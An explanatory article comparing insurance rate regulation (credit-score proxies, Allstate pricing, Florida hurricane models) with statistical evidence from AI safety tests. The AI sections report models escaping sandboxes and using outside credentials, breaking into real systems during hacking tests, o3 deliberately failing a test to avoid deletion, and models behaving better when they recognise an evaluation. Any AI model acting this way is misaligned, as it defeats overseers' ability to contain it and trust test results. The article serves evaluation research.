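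Insurers and their allies objected to even this much while the paper was in draft. NAMIC, a trade association of mutual insurers, argued in *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking* that requiring a causal or intuitive link had no basis in controlling law. R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, argued that the draft went beyond any state's existing review process. Its *Some States Jumping the Gun on Predictive Modeling Review* complained that Washington and Maine had already begun to demand more detail about models that use credit scores. The final paper left several of the hardest questions for later, including how much weight to give causality and how to identify a proxy for a protected class.

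Requiring a rational explanation is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because people can easily invent reasons for a pattern once they have seen it. The history of life insurance has a notorious example.

### Hoffman's death rates

In 1896, the American Economic Association published a book on Black Americans by Frederick Hoffman, statistician to the Prudential Insurance Company. In ten large cities, Hoffman reported yearly death rates of 32.61 per 1,000 among Black residents and 20.12 among white residents. He concluded that "race traits" rather than living conditions explained the gap and would eventually lead to the extinction of Black Americans. *Race and Mortality* (1902), a journal note on one of his articles, quotes him as calling equal insurance rates for the two groups "the height of folly".

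A modern pricing model fitted to the deaths Hoffman studied would almost certainly have given race a large weight and a tiny p-value, and it would have passed a holdout test on other deaths from the same cities. Hoffman also had an explanation that many readers at the time found rational, but he mistakenly treated a difference between groups as proof of its cause.

The mathematician Kelly Miller, in *A Review of Hoffman's Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro* (1897), tested the explanation against the obvious alternative. Hoffman had not compared Black residents with white residents who lived in similar conditions. One of his own sources reported that half of the Black children who died had never received medical attention, which Miller took as evidence that living conditions were to blame. Miller also found similar death rates in places where race could not be the reason:

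| Population | Yearly deaths per 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Black residents of Washington | 32.6 |
| Black residents of Baltimore | 32.8 |
| Munich | 33.4 |
| Königsberg | 31.5 |
| White residents of New Orleans, 1849–1860 | 59.6 |

Some of Miller's other evidence is weaker. He pointed out that southern states had no higher death rates than northern ones in the 1880 census, but the South recorded deaths less completely. The comparison with other cities is more persuasive, and the New Orleans figure shows how much a death rate could fall as sanitation improved.

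Hoffman's forecast also failed its backtest. In the 1890s he wrote that the Black population would probably stop growing after another thirty years, but the census counted about 14 percent more Black Americans in 1930 than in 1920. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Book Review* blames Hoffman's failure to examine his prior assumptions, which led him to read every disparity as confirming them.

*Ending Jim Crow Life Insurance Rates* (Heen, 2009) traces race-based pricing to the 1880s and describes Hoffman's work as an influential rationalisation of what Prudential and Metropolitan Life were already doing. Massachusetts banned the practice in 1884, and several other northern states followed. Insurers responded by leaving those states, telling agents not to seek Black customers, or discriminating less visibly. *The Shifting Rhetoric of Insurance Denial* describes a similar practice in underwriting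 generally, where insurers show regulators numbers but rely internally on subjective judgements of character.

Most large companies had stopped issuing new race-based policies by the mid-1960s, but old policies remained in force. Twenty-two life insurers told the NAIC in 1988 that they still collected race-based premiums on them. American General agreed in 2000 to pay $206 million in restitution, mainly to Black policyholders who had paid up to a third more than white customers for small policies. Heen notes that death rates still differed by race when the industry merged its mortality tables. Insurers gave up race as a predictor because society had rejected it as a basis for prices.

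### Credit scores and proxies for race

Race can still influence a model that excludes it if another variable carries the same information. In proxy discrimination, a variable predicts losses at least partly because it stands in for a protected trait. A variable can also have a disparate impact, raising one group's prices more than another's, without being a proxy in this sense.

In 2007, the US Federal Trade Commission studied car insurance data and found that credit-based insurance scores predicted claims. Using the scores raised the average predicted risk of Black customers by 10 percent and of Hispanic customers by 4.2 percent. To see how much of this came from the scores acting as a proxy for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income, the commission added those traits to the model. The increases fell to 8.9 percent and 3.5 percent, but would have vanished if the scores had been only a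 proxy.

By this test, the proxy effect was real but small, and most of the disparate impact came from differences in scores that also predicted claims within each group. An insurer could cite the study in defence of credit scores, and a critic could reply that Black customers still paid more because of a history that left them with lower scores. More data wouldn't settle this, because the two sides disagree about which test the price must pass. One commissioner dissented from the report, partly because the insurers had supplied the data voluntarily.

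In the survey of regulators by Cavanaugh and colleagues, most of the ten respondents were concerned about the use of credit scores, homeownership, occupation and criminal history unrelated to driving. Most were not concerned about age, driving records or marital status.

### Allstate's second algorithm

A company can also estimate risk well and then set prices that don't match it. In 2020, Maddy Varner and Aaron Sankin of The Markup, an investigative news site, worked with Consumer Reports to analyse a 2013 filing in Maryland by the car insurer Allstate. Allstate had recalculated what its existing customers should pay based on their risk, then proposed a second algorithm to decide how much of each customer's price change to apply.

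The journalists used the filing's records of more than 90,000 customers to work out how the second algorithm behaved, and wrote that it produced a "suckers list" of big spenders. No customer would get a discount of more than half a percent, even if Allstate's own analysis showed a large overpayment. A driver paying $1,200 whose risk justified $1,000 would still pay at least $1,194. Customers due an increase could face rises of up to about 5 percent, or up to 20 percent if they were already paying the highest premiums.

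Maryland rejected the plan as discriminatory. Allstate maintained that its rates complied with state law. Customers dislike sudden increases, which is an innocent reason to phase in a new price gradually, but it doesn't explain why customers who were overpaying should wait for their discounts, or why bigger spenders should face bigger increases.

A holdout test of the risk model could not have revealed any of this, because the problem lay between the model's output and the final price. In its white paper, the NAIC asks insurers to document every adjustment between the model's indicated values and the ones they charge, and warns that softening price changes can weaken the link between price and risk. Reviewers need to connect the model to the prices themselves if a state receives the two separately, as Arizona does under the Arizona Department of Insurance and Financial Institutions' *Predictive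 Modeling Checklist*.

The journalists could do their analysis only because the filing was public. Much of the material the NAIC recommends collecting is likely to be confidential. This protects trade secrets, but it also leaves the regulator as the only outsider able to find such a problem.

### How supervisors examine insurers' AI

Insurance supervisors have since begun asking about AI in general, not just pricing models. Most of their new rules concern how insurers manage their systems, and only a few require insurers to measure outcomes.

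The NAIC's model bulletin, adopted in December 2023 for states to issue, tells insurers to keep a written programme for governing AI. An examiner can ask for the programme, testing records and vendor contracts. The bulletin sets no numerical limit on error or bias, so an insurer can comply by showing it has a sound process.

In March 2026, twelve states began piloting a common questionnaire, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026), from the law firm Foley & Lardner, describes its four parts: how much AI the insurer uses, how it governs the risks, details of its high-risk systems, and the data behind them. The NAIC (2026) reported that states were using it in market conduct and financial examinations and in more general inquiries. Law Week Colorado's *Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot* lists inaccuracy, discrimination,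 lack of transparency, loss of privacy and threats to the insurer's own finances among the harms that regulators were looking for.

Papers for a July meeting of the NAIC (2026) show that every participating state had sent its questions to insurers or was sending them. *The NAIC AI Evaluation Tool Pilot Closes Next Month* (2026), from the software vendor Monitaur, reported that the tool had been renamed the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement and that regulators would revise it in September and October. States planned to use their examination powers to keep the answers confidential, so outsiders may never learn what individual insurers disclosed. Industry groups criticised the pilot before it began, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC group nearly set to kick off pilot test*.

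Colorado goes further with a 2021 law that bars insurers from using outside consumer data or algorithms in a way that unfairly discriminates. This includes using data that correlate with a protected trait and lead to a disproportionately negative outcome that exceeds the "reasonable correlation" with the insurance practice, including losses. The state's first detailed rule required life insurers to set up a governance framework and report on their compliance.

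In 2023, Colorado also published a draft testing rule that would require life insurers to estimate each applicant's race from name and address, then compare approval rates and premiums by race after allowing for factors such as age and tobacco use. A statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approvals, or 5 percent in premiums, would trigger tests of individual variables. The race estimates are a weak point. Of the ten regulators whom Cavanaugh and colleagues surveyed, three disagreed with using the method and one said it had a high error rate.

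New York's Circular Letter No. 7 (2024) sets out a fuller test but doesn't fix a threshold. An insurer should use outside consumer data or AI in underwriting or pricing only if it can establish that the result is not unfairly or unlawfully discriminatory. The insurer first checks whether the system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. One suggested measure is the adverse impact ratio. If an insurer accepts 60 percent of applicants from one group and 80 percent from another, the ratio is 0.75. If the insurer finds a disproportionate effect, it needs a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for it, and must then search for a less discriminatory alternative that meets the same business need. It can't satisfy these requirements just by citing a vendor's assurance.

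The European Union's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, took a broader approach in an August 2025 opinion addressed to national supervisors. EIOPA said insurers should assess how much harm each AI system could do and apply controls in proportion, including records, data checks, fairness measures, explanations and human oversight. The opinion mainly covers systems outside the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act. That category includes pricing for individuals' life and health insurance, so the opinion is most relevant to products such as car and home insurance.

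Critics object that rules like New York's reverse the burden of proof. In US employment law, someone who alleges disparate impact has to show it, the employer then has to justify the practice, and the challenger can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. New York expects the insurer to take all three steps itself, before anyone has complained. An insurer may reasonably protest that it can't rule out every possible proxy or better alternative.

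The objection is weaker for prices in prior-approval states such as California, where the insurer already has to prove that its rate is not unfairly discriminatory. There, only the amount of proof changes. With a specified test, such as Colorado's draft, the insurer at least knows when it has done enough, whereas an open-ended search for alternatives has no obvious end. The insurer also holds the model and the data, so the first step would often not be taken if a rule left it to customers.

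### What exactly the model predicts

A model's accurate predictions can still mislead a regulator if the target differs from what the regulator cares about. The NAIC asks for a clear description of the target variable at Level 1, and a regulator reviewing an AI safety demonstration would need the same description.

Suppose a developer builds a monitor to catch a coding agent that copies passwords out of a company's network. The developer trains the monitor on past cases that human reviewers marked as leaks. The holdout data contains 1,000 real leaks, but the reviewers marked only 600 because the agent had disguised the rest. The monitor catches 594 of those 600 and none of the others. The developer can truthfully report that the monitor caught 99 percent of the marked leaks in holdout data, although it caught only 59 percent of all the real leaks.

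More holdout data of the same kind would only make the 99 percent figure more precise. The developer would have to plant disguised leaks in known locations and count how many the monitor caught to find the gap. Even then, the result would cover only the disguises the testers had thought of.

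## Behavioural tests of AI systems as evidence

Planting disguised leaks and counting how many a monitor catches is a behavioural test. Developers test the models themselves in much the same way, by putting a model in a situation where it could break a rule, recording what it does, and repeating this with many variations. They can produce as many results as they can pay for, without having to wait as an insurer does for claims, but they also choose the situations.

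### From scenarios to a failure rate

A behavioural test needs a set of scenarios and a scoring rule that defines a failure. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of scenarios, and like any sample estimate it has a margin of error.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Siren, a test that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, runs on new models before deploying them. Developers often run AI agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files and networks an agent can reach. Siren gives the model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside that would help it finish. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), an article for the Chinese site DoNews, reports 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The lures are files, login credentials and simulated internet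 services. The task description may stress urgency, but it never tells or permits the model to leave the sandbox. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the first to protect real systems.

Siren has three levels of failure. The mildest is reaching outside the sandbox or trying to, which the newest Claude models did in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios. The middle level is using something from outside. This is probably the measure behind the results Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The new model used outside credentials or files in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for the older Claude Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The most serious level is using something outside without reasonable authorisation, which the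 newest Claude models did in 0.6 to 1.6 percent of scenarios, compared with 25.8 percent for Mythos 5.

Depending on the scoring rule, a developer could truthfully say that its newest models fail about 25 percent, 3 percent or 1 percent of the time. A regulator would want the developer to commit to one rule before running the test.

Scorers also miss cases. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used an automated monitor to detect cheating in its tests of models. It improved the monitor several times and checked it against examples people had identified by hand, but still described the resulting rates as lower bounds.

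### Why 3.1 percent is not a rate in real use

A model's failure rate in real use depends on how often tempting situations arise and how often the model fails in them. Siren measures only the second. If a coding agent encounters an insecure sandbox with a useful file outside it once in 10,000 tasks, a 3.1 percent failure rate means about three failures per million tasks. If this happens once in 100 tasks, the same rate means 310 failures per million. Similarly, an insurer with a study showing that a severe hurricane destroys 3 percent of roofs can't set a premium until it knows how often severe hurricanes occur.

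The second factor also changes with the operating conditions. Anthropic ran Siren without the safeguards its products have. When it added instructions that described the sandbox, stated the limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68 to 96 percent. With two further safeguards, the most serious kind of failure disappeared in five models and fell to 0.1 percent in Mythos 5. Real conditions could also be worse than the test, for instance if an attacker plants instructions in a file the agent reads.

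Failure rates can also vary widely with the choice of situation. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports destructive actions in 0.8 percent of cases in one test and 18 to 25 percent in another, where the testers had already written part of the session. For Mythos 5.1, the most serious failure rate in Siren was 12.7 percent, while Anthropic reported certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the model's monitored responses. Neither of these two figures can substitute for the other, because they count different behaviours and one task can involve many responses.

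The fall from 39 to 3.1 percent is better evidence than either number alone, because both models were tested with the same kind of temptation. Anthropic isn't sure what caused the improvement, but its researchers suspect that training on respecting boundaries helped. If that training used situations much like Siren's, the improvement could be smaller in other situations.

### Size and independence

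For a failure rate p measured on n independent scenarios, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95 percent margin is about twice that. If Mythos 5.2's 3.1 percent came from 1,700 independent scenarios, the margin would be 0.8 percentage points, for a range of 2.3 to 3.9 percent. A test of that size can't show whether Mythos 5.2 fails less often than Opus 5.5, which failed 3.3 percent of the time, but chance can't explain the gap to 39 percent.

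The 1,700 scenarios are probably not independent, because they share 26 sandboxes, with about 65 scenarios in each. If results within a sandbox have a correlation of 0.1, the formula for clustered samples gives an effective sample size of about 230, and the range widens to roughly 1 to 5 percent. A developer could tighten the estimate more by building new kinds of sandbox than by writing more scenarios for the old ones.

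Some tests are much smaller. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes 43 runs in which UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of them (21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 to 35 percent), the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The result is serious, but the estimate is too imprecise to support a numerical bound, and it comes from a single hacking challenge with internet access switched on and the usual safeguards off.

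### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

Some safety claims are about what people can do with a model's help, so the test has to include people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, 77 could use leading AI models and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

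The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five without it (6.6 percent). The trial was too small for a developer to cite as proof that its models give novices no dangerous help.

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Before the trial, the researchers expected far more people to succeed. One forecast was 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it, and they calculated that about 75 people per group would give 90 percent power. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds, which would have meant a rise in the completion rate from 6.6 to 12.3 percent. By the standard formula, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level would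 need roughly 440 people per group to detect that difference with 90 percent power.

The burden of proof determines what follows from a result like this. A regulator that had to prove the models dangerous would fail, because the difference was not significant, but so would a developer that had to prove its models no more than doubled a novice's chance of success. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting success by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

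The other results lean towards some benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model fitted after the trial to pooled data from all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, though the interval again included no effect.

The evidence also aged quickly. The trial ended on 22 August 2025, four days after its newest model, Claude Opus 4.1, arrived. That model was six months old when the paper appeared in February 2026. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 treated the newer model as having the capabilities Anthropic associates with making known chemical or biological weapons.

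Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a different exercise, with teams that included experts. According to the extracts in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), 13 of the 16 participants in a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, since people can't observe how they would have done without help. Graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed Anthropic's higher risk threshold, but doubted that such exercises would reveal a sudden jump in advance.

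### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

By the 3/n rule, a test of several thousand scenarios with no failures can't rule out a failure that happens once in a million uses, and a popular model may answer billions of queries a day.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to learn more from each query than whether a single response contains forbidden information. Testers can estimate the query's chance of producing such a response by sampling many responses to it, or by reading off the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words. A query that failed to get the information in one attempt may still have a one-in-10,000 chance of getting it in the next.

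Much of the risk comes from the few worst queries, so the method predicts how bad the worst one will be in a much larger set:

1. Estimate p, the chance of failure, for each query in the sample.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
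4. Extend the line to the size of the larger set and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions, and the method assumes it is the Gumbel distribution.

To simplify, suppose there are two points instead of ten. In a sample of 1,000 queries, the worst 1 percent each have a failure probability p of at least 0.01 percent, and the single worst has 0.1 percent. A straight line through these points means that −ln p falls to 0.75 times its previous value each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

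| Queries | −ln p | Failure probability of the worst query |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (observed) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (observed) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

The forecast depends heavily on the highest probabilities in the sample. If the worst observed query had a probability of 0.2 percent instead of 0.1, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 5.9 percent, and at 0.05 percent it would be 0.56 percent. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

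Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample was off by a factor of about 250.

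The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error, the remaining 28 percent must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so even large relative errors could be small in absolute terms. More encouragingly, the method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method. Underestimates are the errors that would lead a regulator to approve an unsafe system.

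The researchers also asked whether any of 100,000 sets of instructions would lead a model to choose harmful options, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. When no instructions in the sample made the harmful answer more likely than not, forecasts of that answer's highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points. A model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do as an agent.

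None of these forecasts went beyond a thousandfold increase in queries, so a forecast for billions of queries assumes the line stays straight well beyond the range anyone has checked. The method also assumes that the sample and the real queries come from the same distribution. Attackers break that assumption when they adapt to the model. A flaw triggered only by an unusual phrase also breaks it, because if no sampled query comes close to the phrase, the top ten scores won't reflect the danger.

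### Models that recognise a test

Larger samples and better extrapolation can't help if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Measuring a hurricane doesn't change how hard it blows. Insurers face a mild version of changed behaviour with drivers, who may brake more gently while a tracking device is in the car, but an AI model can adjust to the test itself.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), finds that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

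A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such cases in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

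Suppose a model passes all of 1,000 tests but identifies 960 of them as likely tests. In the worst case, it always behaves well when it identifies a likely test, so only the other 40 results are evidence of how it behaves when it does not. The 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate in those other situations is then about 7 percent instead of 0.3 percent. If the model identifies every test, passing more tests cannot lower the bound.

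Some evidence suggests that models look safer when they are aware of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding it reduced such behaviour. Models can also hide their abilities. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 found a note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the right answers and then deliberately failed the test.

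But the belief that a situation is artificial can also make a model more dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. When Anthropic re-created incidents of this kind with two other models, the models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because the re-created environment really was simulated, the company was cautious about applying the result to the real world. A regulator therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness just by adding a fixed margin to the measured failure rate.

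### Realistic tests and deployment records

Making tests more realistic could make them harder for models to detect. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data or implausible responses from software tools can reveal to a model that it is being tested. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* says that a test should not nudge the model towards the behaviour under study, because the model may take the nudge as an instruction.

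Test scenarios have to become more realistic as models get better at spotting what is missing. In one set of tests, UK AISI found that every model, when asked, could reliably tell the institute's scenarios from real deployment data. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that even the internal states of Llama 3.3, a much older open model, distinguished test prompts from real ones. Realism can also be dangerous: internet access made UK AISI's hacking challenge more lifelike, but it also allowed Mythos 5 to affect outsiders, and the institute no longer enables it by default.

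Testers can instead try to measure a model's awareness of being tested and its effect on behaviour. They can read the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion, but *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a Mythos model whose behaviour reflected this awareness when its reasoning showed no sign of it. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, argues that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to models' internals. They could then run the same scenarios with the awareness suppressed and compare the results. This would come closer to what a regulator needs than a count of transcripts in which the model voices suspicion, though suppressing one internal state may disturb others. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its safety argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

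Records from real use avoid the artificial setting of a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes fixed tests, simulated deployment and monitoring during internal deployment. Records from such monitoring are the closest thing AI has to an insurer's claims data, but no claimant reports it when an agent quietly breaks a rule, so the number of recorded violations depends on how well the developer searches for them.

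Anthropic's search for the break-ins shows how hard that can be, even in a company's own testing and training records. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it had overlooked a set of transcripts of runs that also had internet access, which contained the fourth. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

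A deployment record also covers only the opportunities a model has had. An agent that has spent a year fixing websites without incident has no record of how it behaves when it has the passwords to a power grid.

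## Simulation models: how Florida tests hurricane models

Florida's home insurers once had a similar gap in their records. Before Hurricane Andrew, they usually estimated hurricane costs by averaging a few decades of claims, and no major hurricane had hit South Florida since 1965. A short record can look reassuring just by luck. In 125 years, Florida has had three hurricanes of Category 5, the strongest category. At that rate, a 30-year claims history has about an even chance of containing none.

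Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami in August 1992 as a Category 5 storm and cost insurers about $15.5 billion, nearly four times the previous record for a hurricane. By the usual count, it bankrupted eleven insurers. Within hours of landfall, Applied Insurance Research, a small firm that simulated hurricanes by computer, had warned that insurers' losses could exceed $13 billion, when many insurers expected far less. Insurers soon began to base their hurricane prices on simulations.

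Regulators then had to judge rate filings that depended on secret software from outside firms. In 1995 the legislature created a commission of experts to evaluate the software, partly "to resolve conflicts among actuarial professionals". Under the Florida Statutes, an insurer must use methods or models that the commission has found accurate or reliable, and may not adjust them. The Office of Insurance Regulation still decides on the rate, but the legislature intended the commission's standards to govern a filing unless a preponderance of the evidence shows that the insurer applied them wrongly. Experts therefore argue about a model's soundness once, before the commission, instead of in every filing that uses it.

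### From a storm to an insured loss

A catastrophe model is a computer simulation of many possible disasters and the insured losses they would cause. A hurricane model works in four steps:

1. It generates storms. For each simulated year, the model draws a random number of hurricanes and gives each one a track, a central pressure, a forward speed and a radius of maximum wind, which is the distance from the storm's centre to its strongest winds.
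2. It calculates the wind at each insured building, allowing for the way storms weaken over land and for the trees and buildings that slow the wind near the ground.
3. It converts wind into damage with a vulnerability function, a curve that gives the expected damage to each type of building at each windspeed.
4. It applies the terms of the policy, such as the deductible, which is the part of a loss that the owner pays.

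Suppose a model simulates 10,000 years for a house insured for $300,000, with a $6,000 deductible.

| Peak wind at the house | Years out of 10,000 | Damage as a share of value | Repair cost | Insurer pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80–110 mph | 300 | 2% | $6,000 | $0 |
| 110–140 mph | 80 | 15% | $45,000 | $39,000 |
| Over 140 mph | 20 | 50% | $150,000 | $144,000 |

The insurer pays $6 million over the 10,000 years, or $600 a year on average. That is $2 per $1,000 of insured value, a figure known as the loss cost. The 20 worst years account for almost half of the total. If winds that strong are really twice as common, the average rises to $888 a year.

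Insurers use the same simulation to make decisions about capital and reinsurance. An insurer adds up the losses on all its houses in each simulated year and ranks the years by total loss. If there are 10,000 simulated years, the loss in the 100th-worst has a 1 percent chance of being reached or exceeded in any year. Insurers call this a probable maximum loss, although worse years can happen.

### What the 2025 standards require

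The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025) sets out 38 standards in six groups. Three are new, and the commission significantly revised another 31.

| Group | Standards | Example of a requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General | 4 | Qualified people build, test and review the model |
| Meteorological | 6 | Simulated winds are consistent with observed storms |
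| Statistical | 6 | The model reproduces known losses without bias |
| Vulnerability | 4 | Damage curves combine claims data with engineering analysis |
| Actuarial | 8 | Loss costs fall as deductibles rise |
| Computer and information | 10 | Any revision that changes a Florida loss cost gets a new version number |

For each group of standards, a qualified expert must sign to certify that the model meets them, that the supporting disclosures are accurate, unbiased and complete, and that nobody has influenced the expert's opinion. Another signatory certifies the editing. They must sign again whenever the modeller changes the model or the submission. The experts can be the modeller's own employees, so the signatures record who certified the work but do not make the review independent.

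The most direct check is whether the model can reproduce past losses. The modeller needs claims data from more than two insurers, including Citizens, Florida's state-backed insurer. The comparison must cover Hurricanes Irma (2017), Michael (2018) and Ian (2022), as well as Helene and Milton (2024) where data are available. The modeller breaks the losses down by features such as construction type, coverage or county, because errors in individual categories can cancel out in the total.

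The replication standard sets no numerical tolerance, and it isn't a holdout test like those insurers run on pricing models. Modellers use the same historical storms to calibrate and validate a model, and they use claims data to build its damage curves. A modeller who has already tuned a model to claims from Hurricane Ian learns little from reproducing them. Claims from a storm that struck after the model was finished are much better evidence.

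A model can also match past totals for the wrong reasons. If it overstates the wind and understates the damage that wind does, the two errors may cancel for past storms but produce a bad estimate for a different storm or a sturdier house. The commission therefore requires the meteorological, vulnerability and actuarial components to each be sound, and does not allow an adjustment in one to offset a bias in another.

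Other tests need no loss history. All else equal, loss costs must not rise when a house has better materials or stronger protection against wind. They should generally be lower inland than on the coast, and lower for masonry houses than for timber-framed ones. They must also be above zero in every valid Florida ZIP code. A model can pass all these tests and still be badly wrong about the level of risk, but a failure reveals a mistake that a comparison of statewide totals might miss.

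### Sensitivity and simulation error

The commission also requires modellers to find out which inputs most affect the results. They must vary all the inputs together, because varying one at a time can miss interactions. For example, a larger radius of maximum wind may matter much more in an intense storm than in a weak one.

In the commission's standard exercise, the modeller runs 100 combinations of inputs for each of three hurricane strengths. Every storm moves due west across southern Florida, over a grid with 682 points on land. Each of these points has an identical $100,000 masonry house, so the insured value totals $68.2 million. New modellers have to submit the exercise, and so do existing modellers if they have changed their wind calculation in ways that could affect the conclusions.

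The commission includes results from a 2001 demonstration in which its reviewers estimated how much knowing each input exactly would, on average, reduce the variance of the losses.

| Input | Category 1 | Category 3 | Category 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central pressure | 14.2% | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| Radius of maximum wind | 16.9% | 43.7% | 88.7% |
| Shape of the wind profile | 37.6% | 12.1% | 1.7% |
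| Conversion to surface wind | 15.0% | 15.7% | 12.8% |

Forward speed and the air pressure far from the storm made little difference. The columns don't have to add up to 100 percent, because the relationship between inputs and losses isn't linear. For a Category 5 storm, most of the uncertainty came from the radius of maximum wind, so a modeller with a limited research budget should probably study that first.

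The simulation adds a random error of its own, like the error in a poll. For each county, the standard error must be below 2.5 percent of the loss cost. If the standard deviation of a county's yearly losses is ten times their average, the standard error as a share of the average is 10/√N, where N is the number of simulated years. The requirement is then:

10/√N < 0.025, so N > 160,000 years

A modeller can always meet this standard by simulating more years or sampling more efficiently. Meeting it guarantees that a second run of the same model would give nearly the same answer, but not that the storm frequencies or damage curves are right.

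### From submission to vote

Modelling firms had until the start of November 2026 to ask for a review under the 2025 standards. Reviewers look for gaps in the submissions, and the commission meets in January 2027 to discuss them. A firm that doesn't fill a gap by the deadline has to wait for the next revision of the standards.

A professional team visits each firm between January and April. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology lists eleven team members, whose fields are meteorology, statistics, engineering, actuarial science and computing. The team inspects code and data, questions the staff responsible for each component, and watches the firm run the model. These live tests are meant to stop a firm from recalibrating its model just to produce the results it wants.

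Firms would not reveal their methods at public meetings, where competitors could hear them. Florida law therefore exempts trade secrets in these models from its open-records and open-meetings rules. At the end of a visit, reviewers attest that they have permanently deleted all secret material from their computers. The firm removes any page of their notebooks that contains a trade secret, and the commission's staff keep those pages in a sealed envelope. Commission members can discuss the secrets with the firm at a closed meeting, but the law requires them to record it, and they have to vote in public.

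The votes are due between May and July 2027. The commission holds at least one vote for each group of standards, and any member can ask for a separate vote on a particular standard. The firm has to support its claims of compliance with substantive evidence. To pass, the model needs a majority vote on every standard. If it fails, the firm has 30 days to appeal, and if it loses the appeal, it must wait for the next revision of the standards.

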